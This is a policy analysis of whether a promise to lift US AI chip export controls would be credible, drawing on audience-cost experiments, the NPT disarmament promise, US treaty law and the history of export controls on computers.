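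The size of the pledge also affected what people thought was enough. In a third experiment, with 1,248 participants, the government pledged a cut of either 10 or 30 per cent. After the smaller pledge, 28 per cent preferred a 25 per cent cut to a 10 per cent cut, compared with 36 per cent when there was no pledge. After the larger pledge, 57 per cent preferred it, compared with 65 per cent when the government had pledged exactly 25 per cent. If people treat promises about chips the same way, a government that promises to release only older chips may weaken domestic support for releasing newer ones. If it promises to release everything but can realistically release only some, voters may see less difference between a partial release and none.

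Tingley and Tomz's *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022) examines partial compliance, using a survey of 2,884 Americans from the autumn of 2018. This time every participant read that the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent. Approval was 17 per cent when the government then passed no new laws, 64 per cent when it cut emissions by 5 per cent, and 73 per cent when it kept the whole pledge. Approval was therefore only 9 points lower for a government that made a fifth of the promised cut than for one that made all of it.

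Foreign criticism widened that gap. When participants also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself, approval of the 5 per cent cut fell from 64 to 42 per cent, while approval of the other two outcomes barely changed. The fall was 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. An apology and a promise to do more reduced the overall loss from 22 points to 8, whereas telling other countries not to meddle did little. In a later experiment, criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

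Because every participant in this study read about a pledge, the figures do not separate disapproval of a broken promise from support for cutting emissions. Tingley and Tomz also point out that they measured what people would think if they heard the criticism, which many would not. They add that the effects might have been smaller if they had asked about particular politicians, whose popularity depends on many other things.

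Even so, the results suggest that a government could easily renege on a promise to lift chip controls. It could release a few older chips on the due date, say that more would follow, and keep most of its domestic support unless foreign governments complained loudly enough for voters to notice. In a dispute over chips, those complaints might come from Beijing, and American voters who accept foreign criticism of their climate policy may be less receptive to a strategic rival asking for advanced hardware.

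These experiments measure reactions to promises about troops, trade and emissions. None concerns AI, so any estimate for chip controls has to be extrapolated from them.

### The historical record

Historical studies support the theory less than experiments do. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons.

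First, leaders avoid committing themselves clearly. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the leader did not already have. Leaders usually left the timing and form of their response open. To retreat, they could say that the threat did not cover what the opponent had done, or that some minor measure had carried it out. A government that wanted to keep its chip controls could similarly say that a new chip fell outside the promise, or that approving a handful of export licences fulfilled it.

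Snyder and Borghard's second reason is that the public cares more about the policy than about a leader's consistency. They found no case in which a public that preferred a softer policy punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public was already hawkish and had pushed the leader to make the threat. The equivalent for a sunset on AI restrictions would be a public that already wanted them lifted and had pressed for the promise. These cases give little reason to expect voters who prefer the restrictions to punish a leader for keeping them.

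Thirdly, people care about their country's honour and its reputation for resolve whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat, so the threat itself adds little to the political damage from backing down. When the leader has made a promise to a rival, these concerns could even lead voters to favour reneging, if they saw the release of advanced chips as weakness. Lastly, authoritarian governments that receive a threat do not see democratic politics as the theory assumes. The same could be true of governments that receive a promise.

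The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *Audience Costs* (2012), examined about a dozen crises between great powers and also found little evidence that audience costs had been decisive in any of them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), re-examined the statistical evidence that democracies make more effective threats. They found that the standard datasets contained few threats of any kind, and few successful ones by democracies. In a newer dataset built around explicit demands, democracies were no more successful than other states.

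All three works study threats, usually in fast-moving crises, so they apply only indirectly to a promise due in five years. Snyder and Borghard's finding about policy and consistency probably carries over best, because it concerns what voters want from their leaders and does not depend on the speed of events.

### Costs that leaders avoid

Defenders of the theory can answer the historical evidence with an argument Kenneth Schultz made in 2001. If audience costs are real and leaders know about them, leaders will avoid commitments they may have to break, so the largest costs will never appear in the historical record.

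Suppose three leaders would lose 2, 6 and 12 points of support if they broke a certain commitment. Making the commitment is worth 4 points to each of them, and each sees an even chance of having to break it later, so their expected losses are 1, 3 and 6 points. The first two leaders make the commitment, and the third does not. A historian who studied the broken commitments would find losses of 2 and 6 points, an average of 4, although the average for all three leaders is nearly 7. The historian's cases would also exclude the leader whom the commitment would have bound most.

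This argument shows that a shortage of punished leaders is not good evidence that punishment is rare or mild. It is also why Tomz turned to experiments, in which the researcher decides at random which president backs down. But it does not show that audience costs exist, since there would also be few punished leaders if they didn't.

The argument that fear of punishment at home stops leaders from bluffing also doesn't fit all the historical evidence. If it were right, historians should be able to find leaders worrying about such punishment in private. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but conclude that they do so mainly because empty threats are bad policy. And if democratic leaders made only the threats they were prepared to carry out, those threats should succeed more often than those of other states, but Downes and Sechser did not find that they do.

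The argument is even weaker for promises that fall due many years later. A leader who expects to be out of office by then has little reason to fear the penalty, and so little reason to avoid making the promise. The historical record should therefore contain many such promises, including broken ones. If the leaders who broke them went unpunished, that would count against the theory, and its defenders could not easily explain it by saying that leaders had been too cautious to promise.

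Statistical models can partly account for leaders' caution. Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco tried this in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, using monthly records of disputes between 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. In their model, governments look ahead when deciding whether to start a dispute, and a government suffers a loss if it backs down while its opponent stands firm. For each country, they estimated the loss that would best explain when governments started disputes, stood firm or gave way. By their estimates, backing down hurt the government in every country.

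They then used the model to estimate the effect of raising those costs. They counted each pair of countries twice, once from each side. A larger cost would make a country less likely to back down in 78 per cent of cases and its opponent more likely to back down in 75 per cent. Both results fit the idea of tying hands.

However, the model counts anything that makes backing down unpleasant as an audience cost, even if the leader made no public threat and voters had nothing to do with it. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco say that their estimates cannot be compared with the losses of approval in survey experiments. The estimates show that governments behave as though they would suffer for backing down, but they do not show that voters punish broken promises.

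Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's comparison of countries is more directly relevant to the United States and China. Audience costs tended to be larger in democracies and in countries with a free press, but these relationships were weak. The strongest relationship was with rivalry: countries with more international rivals had smaller audience costs. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that democratic voters give their leaders more freedom in disputes with rivals. If voters are equally lenient about promises, leaders would face smaller audience costs for breaking a promise to lift restrictions on a rival than for breaking most other promises.

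## Ratified treaties in US law: the nuclear disarmament promise

Even if voters would forgive a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, the law might still bind the leader, because ratification turns a promise into a legal obligation. The longest-running test of such an obligation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states with nuclear weapons made a promise to states that agreed to do without them.

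### The promise and the 1995 extension

The NPT took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear programmes. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and the promise in Article VI, which commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on "effective measures" for ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and for nuclear disarmament.

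Inspectors can usually tell whether a non-nuclear state is keeping its side of the bargain, but it is much harder to tell whether a nuclear state is negotiating in good faith. Article VI sets no deadline or number of warheads and appoints nobody to judge compliance. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, concluded in a 1996 advisory opinion that the negotiations must lead to disarmament, InDepthNews reports, but advisory opinions do not bind states.

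For its first 25 years, the treaty gave the non-nuclear states some collective leverage. It required a conference in 1995 at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Some non-aligned states wanted fixed periods, which would have let them periodically reconsider their restraint in light of what the nuclear powers had done. The conference instead extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote.

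In exchange, the nuclear powers made further promises, including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Dozens of campaigners and former officials said in the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) that nine states must still ratify the treaty before it can take effect, and that the United States has threatened to resume testing.

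The 1995 decision lowered *L*, the losses other than audience costs that a nuclear state would suffer by reneging. A dissatisfied member can still leave the NPT, but leaving might alarm its neighbours and bring sanctions, and would do little to hurt the nuclear powers. The remaining forum for pressing those powers on disarmament is a review conference every five years, which by custom adopts its final document by consensus. The conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure to several disputes, above all one between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. The conference can therefore break down over issues other than the nuclear powers' disarmament. A state that accepts limits on its AI development in return for a later release of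 chips would be in a stronger position if those limits expired unless renewed at about the time the release fell due.

### How each side reads the record

At the 2026 conference, the American delegate Christopher Yeaw called Article VI an obligation and "not an aspiration". Yeaw said the United States had eliminated thousands of nuclear weapons since the 1990s, stopped producing fissile material for weapons, and offered the other nuclear states proposals on transparency and risk reduction (United States, 2026). Yeaw blamed Russia for undermining New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, and urged Russia and China to negotiate. China's delegation blamed "a certain nuclear superpower" for making disarmament harder in its *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

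The campaigners' statement concludes that none of the five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be complying. New START has expired without a replacement, China is expanding its arsenal, France has announced that it will too, and the five are not negotiating disarmament. InDepthNews quotes an American remark from the end of the conference: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

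The American account and the critics' account are mostly compatible on the facts. The United States dismantled thousands of weapons, and the five powers are not now negotiating. The two sides dispute whether past reductions satisfy a duty to negotiate, and whether one state's refusal to talk excuses another. Article VI provides no way to settle either question. The reductions also do not show that the promise worked, because Washington and Moscow had their own reasons to cut their arsenals after the Cold War.

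### The Marshall Islands go to court

The United States detonated 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which joined the NPT in 1995. In April 2014, the Marshall Islands sued the United States in a federal court in California. It asked the court to declare that the United States was breaching Article VI and to order the US government to take all necessary steps to comply within a year, including calling negotiations. The NPT has no procedure for dealing with alleged breaches. The United States stopped accepting the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, so that court could hear a case against it only with its consent.

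The California court dismissed the suit, and a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal in July 2017 in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States*. The Ninth Circuit explained why no American court could decide whether the United States had negotiated in good faith.

The Marshall Islands argued that US courts must enforce treaties because the Constitution makes them part of "the supreme Law of the Land". The judges answered that a treaty can be law without giving courts a rule to apply. Courts can enforce a self-executing treaty provision as soon as the United States ratifies it. A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States internationally, but US courts will not enforce it without further legislation. Some non-self-executing provisions call for action by the president rather than a new law.

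The judges put Article VI in this category partly because it calls for negotiations, which only the president can conduct, and for a further treaty, which would need the Senate's consent. The parties "undertake to pursue" these things in the future, with no time or place specified. The treaty never defines "effective measures", and the judges saw no legal standard for "an early date". Enforcing the article would also have put a trial judge in charge of American nuclear diplomacy, which the Constitution leaves to the president.

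The judges then looked for signs that the president or the Senate had meant courts to enforce Article VI, and found none. In the Senate debate of 1969, J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, urged senators to approve the treaty partly because "nobody is going to be able to enforce the Treaty against us". Asked what would happen if the United States needed to give nuclear weapons to an ally in a crisis, he said it would simply violate the treaty. The judges noted that Fulbright was wrong to treat the treaty as having no domestic legal status. But his remarks are some evidence against the idea that ratification raises audience costs by giving senators a stake in compliance, since a leading supporter of the NPT was reassuring colleagues that their votes would commit the country to very little.

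The suit also failed because a plaintiff in federal court must show an injury that the court can remedy. The California judge had reasoned that an order against one country could not produce disarmament, which also depends on other countries. The Ninth Circuit instead reasoned that courts cannot remedy a breach of Article VI because they cannot enforce it. Asking only for a declaration would not have helped, because a court can declare a party's rights only where it could also enforce them.

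Lastly, the judges applied the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to the president and Congress. The Marshall Islands had argued that courts often judge good faith, for example in labour negotiations. The judges replied that they would also have to decide which disarmament measures were effective and what counted as ending an arms race.

Much of this reasoning would not apply to a well-written promise to lift chip controls. The United States can stop requiring export licences without negotiating with anyone, and a court can tell whether a deadline has passed. However, the Ninth Circuit also cited the legal scholar Carlos Vázquez's suggestion that courts might decline to enforce some treaties, however precise, because they bear too closely on national security. Vázquez's example was an agreement to dismantle weapons. Government lawyers would probably make the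 same argument about an agreement to release advanced chips to a rival.

### When a treaty is law that courts apply

The Supreme Court distinguished the two kinds of treaty in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over land in territory that Spain had ceded to the United States. The English text of the treaty said that Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall read this as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants later, so the court could not confirm them itself. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the court considered the Spanish text, which said that the grants would "remain" confirmed. On that reading, the treaty had already protected the owners, and courts could enforce it. Whether courts could enforce a promise to lift restrictions could likewise depend on whether the treaty says that a government will end them or that they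 end.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows that even a president who wants to comply with a treaty may be unable to. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican prisoners whom officials had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to carry out the ruling, and Texas refused. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions, but the Supreme Court held that neither these words nor the president acting alone could make the ruling enforceable in American courts. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, in August 2008.

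This was what Putnam called involuntary defection. A president would find chip controls easier to lift, since most are regulations that the executive branch can change. But if Congress had put the restrictions into a statute, a president who had promised to lift them might need Congress to act first. The Congressional Research Service (2015) notes that executive agreements can be non-self-executing too, so bypassing the Senate does not avoid this problem.

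### What a later Congress can undo

A self-executing treaty has the same rank in American law as a statute. When the two conflict, courts apply the newer one, a principle called the later-in-time rule. In the standard case, *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers of Dominican sugar claimed that a treaty entitled them to the duty-free treatment that Hawaiian sugar received. But Congress had since passed a statute that taxed sugar and made no exception for Dominican goods. The Supreme Court said that judges should try to give effect to both a treaty and a statute, but that the later one prevails if they cannot. The Dominican government could take any complaint to the American government, but not to the courts.

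If the Senate approved a self-executing treaty ending chip controls on 1 January 2032, the treaty would override any earlier statute that required them. If Congress then passed a law in 2031 to keep the controls, American courts would apply the new law. Exporters would still need a licence, even though the United States would be violating international law.

Putting the promise in a statute does not solve this problem, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A law that ended chip controls in 2032 could not stop a later Congress from amending it or require a two-thirds vote to do so. Passing any new law is difficult, however, and in the Senate it usually takes 60 votes to end debate. That difficulty would protect the promise if the statute ended the controls automatically.

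Congress can sometimes make it expensive for its successors to change course. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that federal regulators had promised them by contract. Congress was free to change the rules, but the government owed damages for breaking the contracts. The government could in principle sign similar contracts with chip exporters, promising compensation if export controls outlasted their end date. The contracts would have to state clearly that the government bears the risk of a change in the law. Even then, the compensation would go to American companies rather than to the country still waiting for chips.

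### Leaving the treaty

A president may be able to withdraw from a treaty without Congress, since the Constitution does not address withdrawal. In 1979, Senator Barry Goldwater and other lawmakers sued President Jimmy Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan without their approval. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, with no majority opinion on who holds the power to withdraw. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) describes a similar challenge to George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which failed when a federal judge called it a political question.

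The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In 2019, Congress tried to slow any US withdrawal by requiring four months' notice before the president began the process. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2020 without giving that notice, and the United States was out by November. The Justice Department argued that the requirement interfered with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy". No court ruled on that argument.

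Congress has since gone further to protect US membership of NATO. In July 2023 the Senate voted 65 to 28 to limit withdrawal, as Marine Corps Times' *With eyes on Trump, Senate votes to make NATO withdrawal harder* (2023) reported, and the limit became law that December. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, the president may not suspend or leave the treaty without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The statute also forbids spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty*. The president must notify two congressional committees at least 180 days before acting, according to PolicyRisk. The Congressional Research Service notes that this is the only statute that bars a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally.

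Nobody has tested that law. In its 2020 opinion, the Justice Department said that Congress cannot restrict withdrawal at all. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the opinion does not bind Congress or the courts, and that the statute might affect whether judges agree to hear a challenge. If they heard one, the president's case would be weaker than in the earlier disputes, because courts treat presidential power as lowest when Congress has forbidden the act. Nevitt and Patel doubt that courts would step in even then.

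The most recent withdrawal is from the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved without opposition in 1992. On 7 January 2026, President Trump directed the government to leave it, along with dozens of other agreements and organisations. The United Nations (2026) recorded formal notice on 27 February, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after that. The exit was still pending in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

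Most legal scholars think Trump could do this. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* gives the mainstream view: a president may leave a treaty if international law allows it and neither Congress nor the Senate, when it consented to the treaty, set limits on leaving. The convention allows withdrawal on a year's notice, and Congress had passed no law against it. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, Koh (2018), a former State Department legal adviser, argues that presidents have no such general power and proposes that leaving an agreement should need the same degree of approval as entering it. No court has adopted that rule. Michael Gerrard, an environmental lawyer at Columbia University, calls the question open in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*.

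Scholars also disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without a new Senate vote. Gerrard considers this unsettled too, while Nevitt and Patel think the 1992 consent still stands, a view also found in the Just Security analysis. If they are right, one president could withdraw the United States from a treaty and the next could rejoin it. That might be little comfort to a foreign government that had been promised the release of chips, since a four-year gap would cover several generations of hardware.

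Just Security notes that the United States failed to submit a mandatory emissions report in 2025, while it was still a party to the climate convention. A law modelled on the NATO statute would not prevent this kind of reneging.

### Whether treaties last longer

If presidents can leave treaties so easily, a ratified treaty may be little more binding than an executive agreement. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared how long treaties and executive agreements last. Nyarko used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of international agreements the United States is party to, and counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list.

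The statistical method, survival analysis, estimates the chance that an agreement still in force will end in a given year, so it can include agreements of different ages and those that have not yet ended. In an invented example, 2 per cent of treaties and 4 per cent of executive agreements drop off the list each year. After ten years, about 82 of every 100 treaties would remain, but only about 66 executive agreements.

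Nyarko found that treaties were less likely to drop off the list, even after allowing for other differences, such as which president made the agreement. Nyarko attributes this to the political cost of winning the Senate's consent, and concludes that choosing a treaty signals a stronger commitment. The finding supports Martin's theory and is evidence against Hathaway's doubts that treaties are more dependable.

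The main difficulty is that presidents choose the form of an agreement. They may send the Senate mainly those they already expect to last, which would fit Martin's own theory. Treaties would then last longer even if the Senate's vote did nothing to preserve them. Controlling for the president and other recorded differences helps, but it cannot remove unrecorded ones, such as how much both governments wanted the agreement. To measure the effect of ratification itself, a researcher would need similar agreements that took different forms more or less by chance. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal does not meet this condition, because strong opposition in the Senate gave President Obama a reason not to submit it as a treaty.

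How long an agreement lasts is also an imperfect measure of commitment. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019), replying to Nyarko, describes it as a proxy for durability. The proxy is especially poor for a sunset bargain, because a five-year agreement leaves the list after five years even if both sides keep their promises, whereas Article VI has stayed on it for more than half a century. Nyarko's result suggests that a ratified promise is more likely to stay in force, but not that a government is more likely to perform it when it falls due.

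### A sunset clause that a court could enforce

The rulings on self-execution suggest how negotiators would have to write a promise to lift chip controls. The Ninth Circuit cited the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, under which judges consider whether a provision is precise enough for them to apply and whether its drafters meant it to take effect without further action by politicians. The following clauses are invented.

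| Wording | Likely treatment in an American court |
|---|---|
| The parties undertake to work towards lifting chip controls at an early date. | Unenforceable, for much the same reasons as Article VI. |
| The United States shall lift its chip controls once advanced AI is safe. | Probably unenforceable, because officials would have to judge what is safe. |
| The United States shall repeal its chip controls by 1 January 2032. | Precise, but doubtful, because Congress or an agency would still have to act. |
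| From 1 January 2032, exporters need no licence under any law for the chips listed in the annex, and may sue in federal court to enforce this article. | The best chance of enforcement. |

The words "under any law" matter because the government could otherwise end the controls under one law and reimpose them under another. The list of chips would need a technical definition, such as a performance threshold, that a judge could apply without deciding which chips are dangerous. A national security exception would badly weaken the clause if the president alone could invoke it. The Senate could help by stating in its resolution of consent that the article is self-executing, though it has often declared that treaties are not.

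Negotiators would also have to deal with withdrawal. If the treaty allowed a president to leave on a year's notice, the president could benefit from almost five years of other countries' restraint and give notice just in time to avoid the final duty to lift controls. The treaty could bar withdrawal in its last years or keep that duty in force after withdrawal. Congress could also limit the president's power to withdraw, as it did for NATO.

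It would be safer for Congress to enact the end date as a statute alongside the treaty. Courts could then apply an ordinary American law without having to decide whether the treaty is self-executing. A president's withdrawal from the treaty would not repeal the statute. A later Congress could still repeal it, no matter how it was drafted.

Courts can enforce a treaty clause only if someone has the right to sue over it. The Ninth Circuit said that it would be extraordinary for a country to open its courts to other treaty parties without an explicit provision, so a foreign government would need the treaty or a statute to give it that right. Members of Congress have had little success in cases over treaty withdrawal. The most promising plaintiff would be an American exporter that had lost a sale because officials still demanded a licence. Similarly, the Ninth Circuit's example of an enforceable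 treaty was the Warsaw Convention on air travel, which sets out where and how people can sue airlines for damages.

Even if a provision is treated as self-executing, exporters would not automatically have a right to sue under it. Congress has sharply limited lawsuits over export controls, so the clause or a statute would have to create that right expressly. Without it, a company could ship the chips unlicensed and argue, if prosecuted, that the license requirement had expired, but few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that argument. Even with a right to sue, a chip maker might hesitate to use it while it needed the same officials to approve its other exports.

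## US export controls that outlasted their reasons

A law that ended chip controls on a fixed date would be hard to break if keeping them required a new act of Congress. The main US export law had an expiry date for decades. It expired more than once, but exporters still needed licences the next day.

The United States also kept computer export limits that ordinary machines had already exceeded, and took about fourteen years to relax its controls on commercial satellites. These cases show how restrictions outlast their original reasons, and a promised sunset would face the same obstacles. They are not evidence about the consequences of breaking a promise to lift restrictions, because the United States had not promised any foreign state that these would end.

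### The Export Administration Act

In 1949, Congress created a peacetime system of export controls, mainly to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. It loosened the system in 1969 and rewrote it as the Export Administration Act of 1979. The act let the president control dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but it would expire unless Congress periodically extended it.

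The original reason weakened when the Soviet bloc collapsed. In 1994 the United States and its allies dissolved CoCom, the committee through which they had coordinated their controls since 1949. Under its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, members cannot block one another's sales. By then Washington had found new reasons for controls, above all to limit the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

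The Export Administration Act first lapsed in September 1990. President George H. W. Bush kept its regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president wide control over foreign transactions once he or she declares a national emergency. The emergency Bush declared was the export law's expiry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* sets out most of the steps that followed.

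| Date | What happened | Basis of the controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | The act lapsed and Bush declared an emergency | Emergency powers |
| 1993 and 1994 | Congress passed two temporary extensions | The 1979 act |
| August 1994 | The second extension ran out and President Clinton issued Executive Order 12924 | Emergency powers |
| November 2000 | Congress revived the act until 20 August 2001 | The 1979 act |
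| August 2001 | President George W. Bush issued Executive Order 13222 | Emergency powers |
| August 2018 | President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act | The 2018 act |

The controls rested on emergency powers for about 23 of the 24 years from August 1994 to August 2018. Presidents left no gap for exporters to use. Clinton signed his order on 19 August 1994, the day before the act expired, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). Presidents then renewed the emergency every year. In the Federal Register's *Notice of August 14, 2002* (2002), Bush said he was renewing it because Congress had not renewed the act. The bureau later became BIS.

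A president could have ended the controls by letting the emergency lapse, and Congress could have legislated. But hardly anyone in either branch wanted no controls at all, and the dispute was over how strict they should be. The House passed a replacement law in 1996, but the Senate never voted on it. A Senate committee unanimously approved another in 1999, but several senators had security concerns and it went no further. On 6 September 2001, the Senate voted 85 to 14 for a new act that the Bush administration supported. Two House committees amended the House version, one before that vote and one after it. The administration opposed the changes, and the bill died. One obstacle was a proposal to lift controls on goods already sold in large volumes, which some members feared would release sensitive technology on a large scale.

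Supporters of looser controls and supporters of tighter ones both wanted a new law, but the controls continued without one, so neither side had to accept the other's terms. An expiry date puts pressure on legislators only if something they value will stop.

Emergency powers made the system weaker, but exporters still needed a licence. Enforcement agents lost their police powers and had to become special deputy marshals. The maximum penalties were lower until Congress raised them in 2007. American officials were also urging Russia, China and other countries to strengthen their export laws while the US law had expired.

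Congress dealt with the lapses in 2018 by passing a law with no expiry date. The U.S. Code's *Export Administration* (2020) records that this law repealed the 1979 act except for three sections, which cover sanctions for spreading missiles, spreading chemical or biological weapons, and breaking multilateral export controls. Those sections still depended on emergency powers, so presidents kept renewing the emergency declared in 2001. The Federal Register's *Notice of August 13, 2024* (2024) renewed it 23 years after the original order.

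The 1979 act also required the commerce secretary to lift controls on an item if the secretary found that controlled countries could buy it elsewhere in sufficient quantity and comparable quality. The controls could stay only if the president judged that lifting them would harm national security. Congress created an office to collect the evidence, but by 2010 it no longer existed and another office had taken over the task.

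US officials were slow to respond to foreign competition in thermal cameras of the kind that firefighters use. In May 2009, BIS lifted some licence requirements on them for 36 allied countries. An industry source quoted by the Congressional Research Service said that it had taken three years to get BIS engaged and another three for it to reach agreement with the Defense Department. A promise to release AI chips once China could make comparable ones would be vulnerable to the same kind of delay, because American officials would decide when to assess China's chips and what counted as comparable.

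### Rating computers and sorting countries

In the 1990s, the US government decided which computers needed an export licence by their "composite theoretical performance", an estimate of peak arithmetic speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A computer with several processors was rated somewhat below the sum of their individual ratings. For example, one Intel Pentium III Xeon chip of early 2000 rated about 1,300 MTOPS, and a server with eight of them about 9,000. Today's chip rules use total processing performance for a similar purpose.

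The rating left out much of what makes a computer useful, such as how quickly its processors can reach its memory. Thresholds based on it also became outdated quickly. In 1992 the Commerce Department set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS, and within a few years high-end personal computers sold in ordinary shops rated 200 to 250. The department raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into tiers for high-performance computer exports, as the AI Diffusion Rule later did for AI chips. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) lists the original limits.

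| Tier | Examples | Most powerful computer allowed without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Licences required, and normally refused |

The administration relied on a Stanford University study that concluded computing power was spreading too widely for the old limits to work. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the study in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO found that the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not examined how countries of concern could use them for military purposes.

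Under the new rules, exporters judged for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Some judged badly or broke the rules. GAO (1998) reported that 17 computers had illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1997 American officials traced a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military research institute, which returned it.

### Notice and waiting periods

Those sales gave Congress a reason to take some of the decision away from the president. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, had proposed requiring a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a Tier 3 country. The House adopted a version of this and the Senate rejected it, both by large margins, and negotiators from the two chambers settled on requiring advance notice instead. Clinton signed this requirement into law in November 1997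 as part of the defence act for fiscal 1998, although his administration and the computer industry had opposed it.

Under the controls reproduced in the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any Tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the arms control agency. If any of them, or Commerce itself, objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Otherwise the sale could go ahead without one.

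The president could raise the 2,000 limit, but only after sending Congress a report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. The new limit would take effect 180 days later. Removing a country from Tier 3 required a similar report and a 120-day wait. The statute barred the president from removing China, Russia, India, Israel or Pakistan.

William Reinsch, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, predicted that the "absurdity of this provision will become obvious within a short period of time".

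### A personal computer above the limit

In September 1999 Apple introduced the G4, a single-processor personal computer rated at about 2,700 MTOPS, 35 per cent above the limit for advance notice. Clinton had already decided to raise the limit to 6,500 and sent his report to Congress on 26 July. His officials considered machines below that level too widely available to control.

The administration was also raising the separate limit above which civilian buyers in Tier 3 needed a licence. The 1997 statute imposed no waiting period on that change, so it took effect sooner than the other part of the same decision.

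| Limit for Tier 3 | Old | New | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for civilian buyers | 7,000 MTOPS | 12,300 MTOPS | 3 August 1999 |
| Advance notice | 2,000 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS | 23 January 2000 |

The G4 was far below both licence limits, yet for about four months every sale to some 50 countries needed a notice. Hoydysh (2000), who represented a coalition of computer companies that included Apple, told senators in *Prepared Testimony of Dan Hoydysh* that Apple could not sell the computer in those countries at all. The statute did not ban the sales, and the ten-day delay was short. The larger difficulty was that a notice had to name the final user, whom manufacturers did not know because they sold personal computers through chains of distributors.

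By May 2000 the limit was 6,500, and an eight-processor Xeon server rated about 9,000. In February Clinton had announced a further increase to 12,500, but it could not take effect until August. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports' *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export Control Proposal* said that even this limit would soon be too low, because a server with four of Intel's forthcoming Itanium chips would rate 23,731.

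The industry's forecasts tended to be too early. It expected the Itanium in the second half of 2000, but Intel released the chip in 2001. In 1995 it predicted that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, but critics said they still were not in 1999. Computers did become faster, as the industry had predicted, and by 2004 most new desktops rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the limit Congress had set in the 1997 statute.

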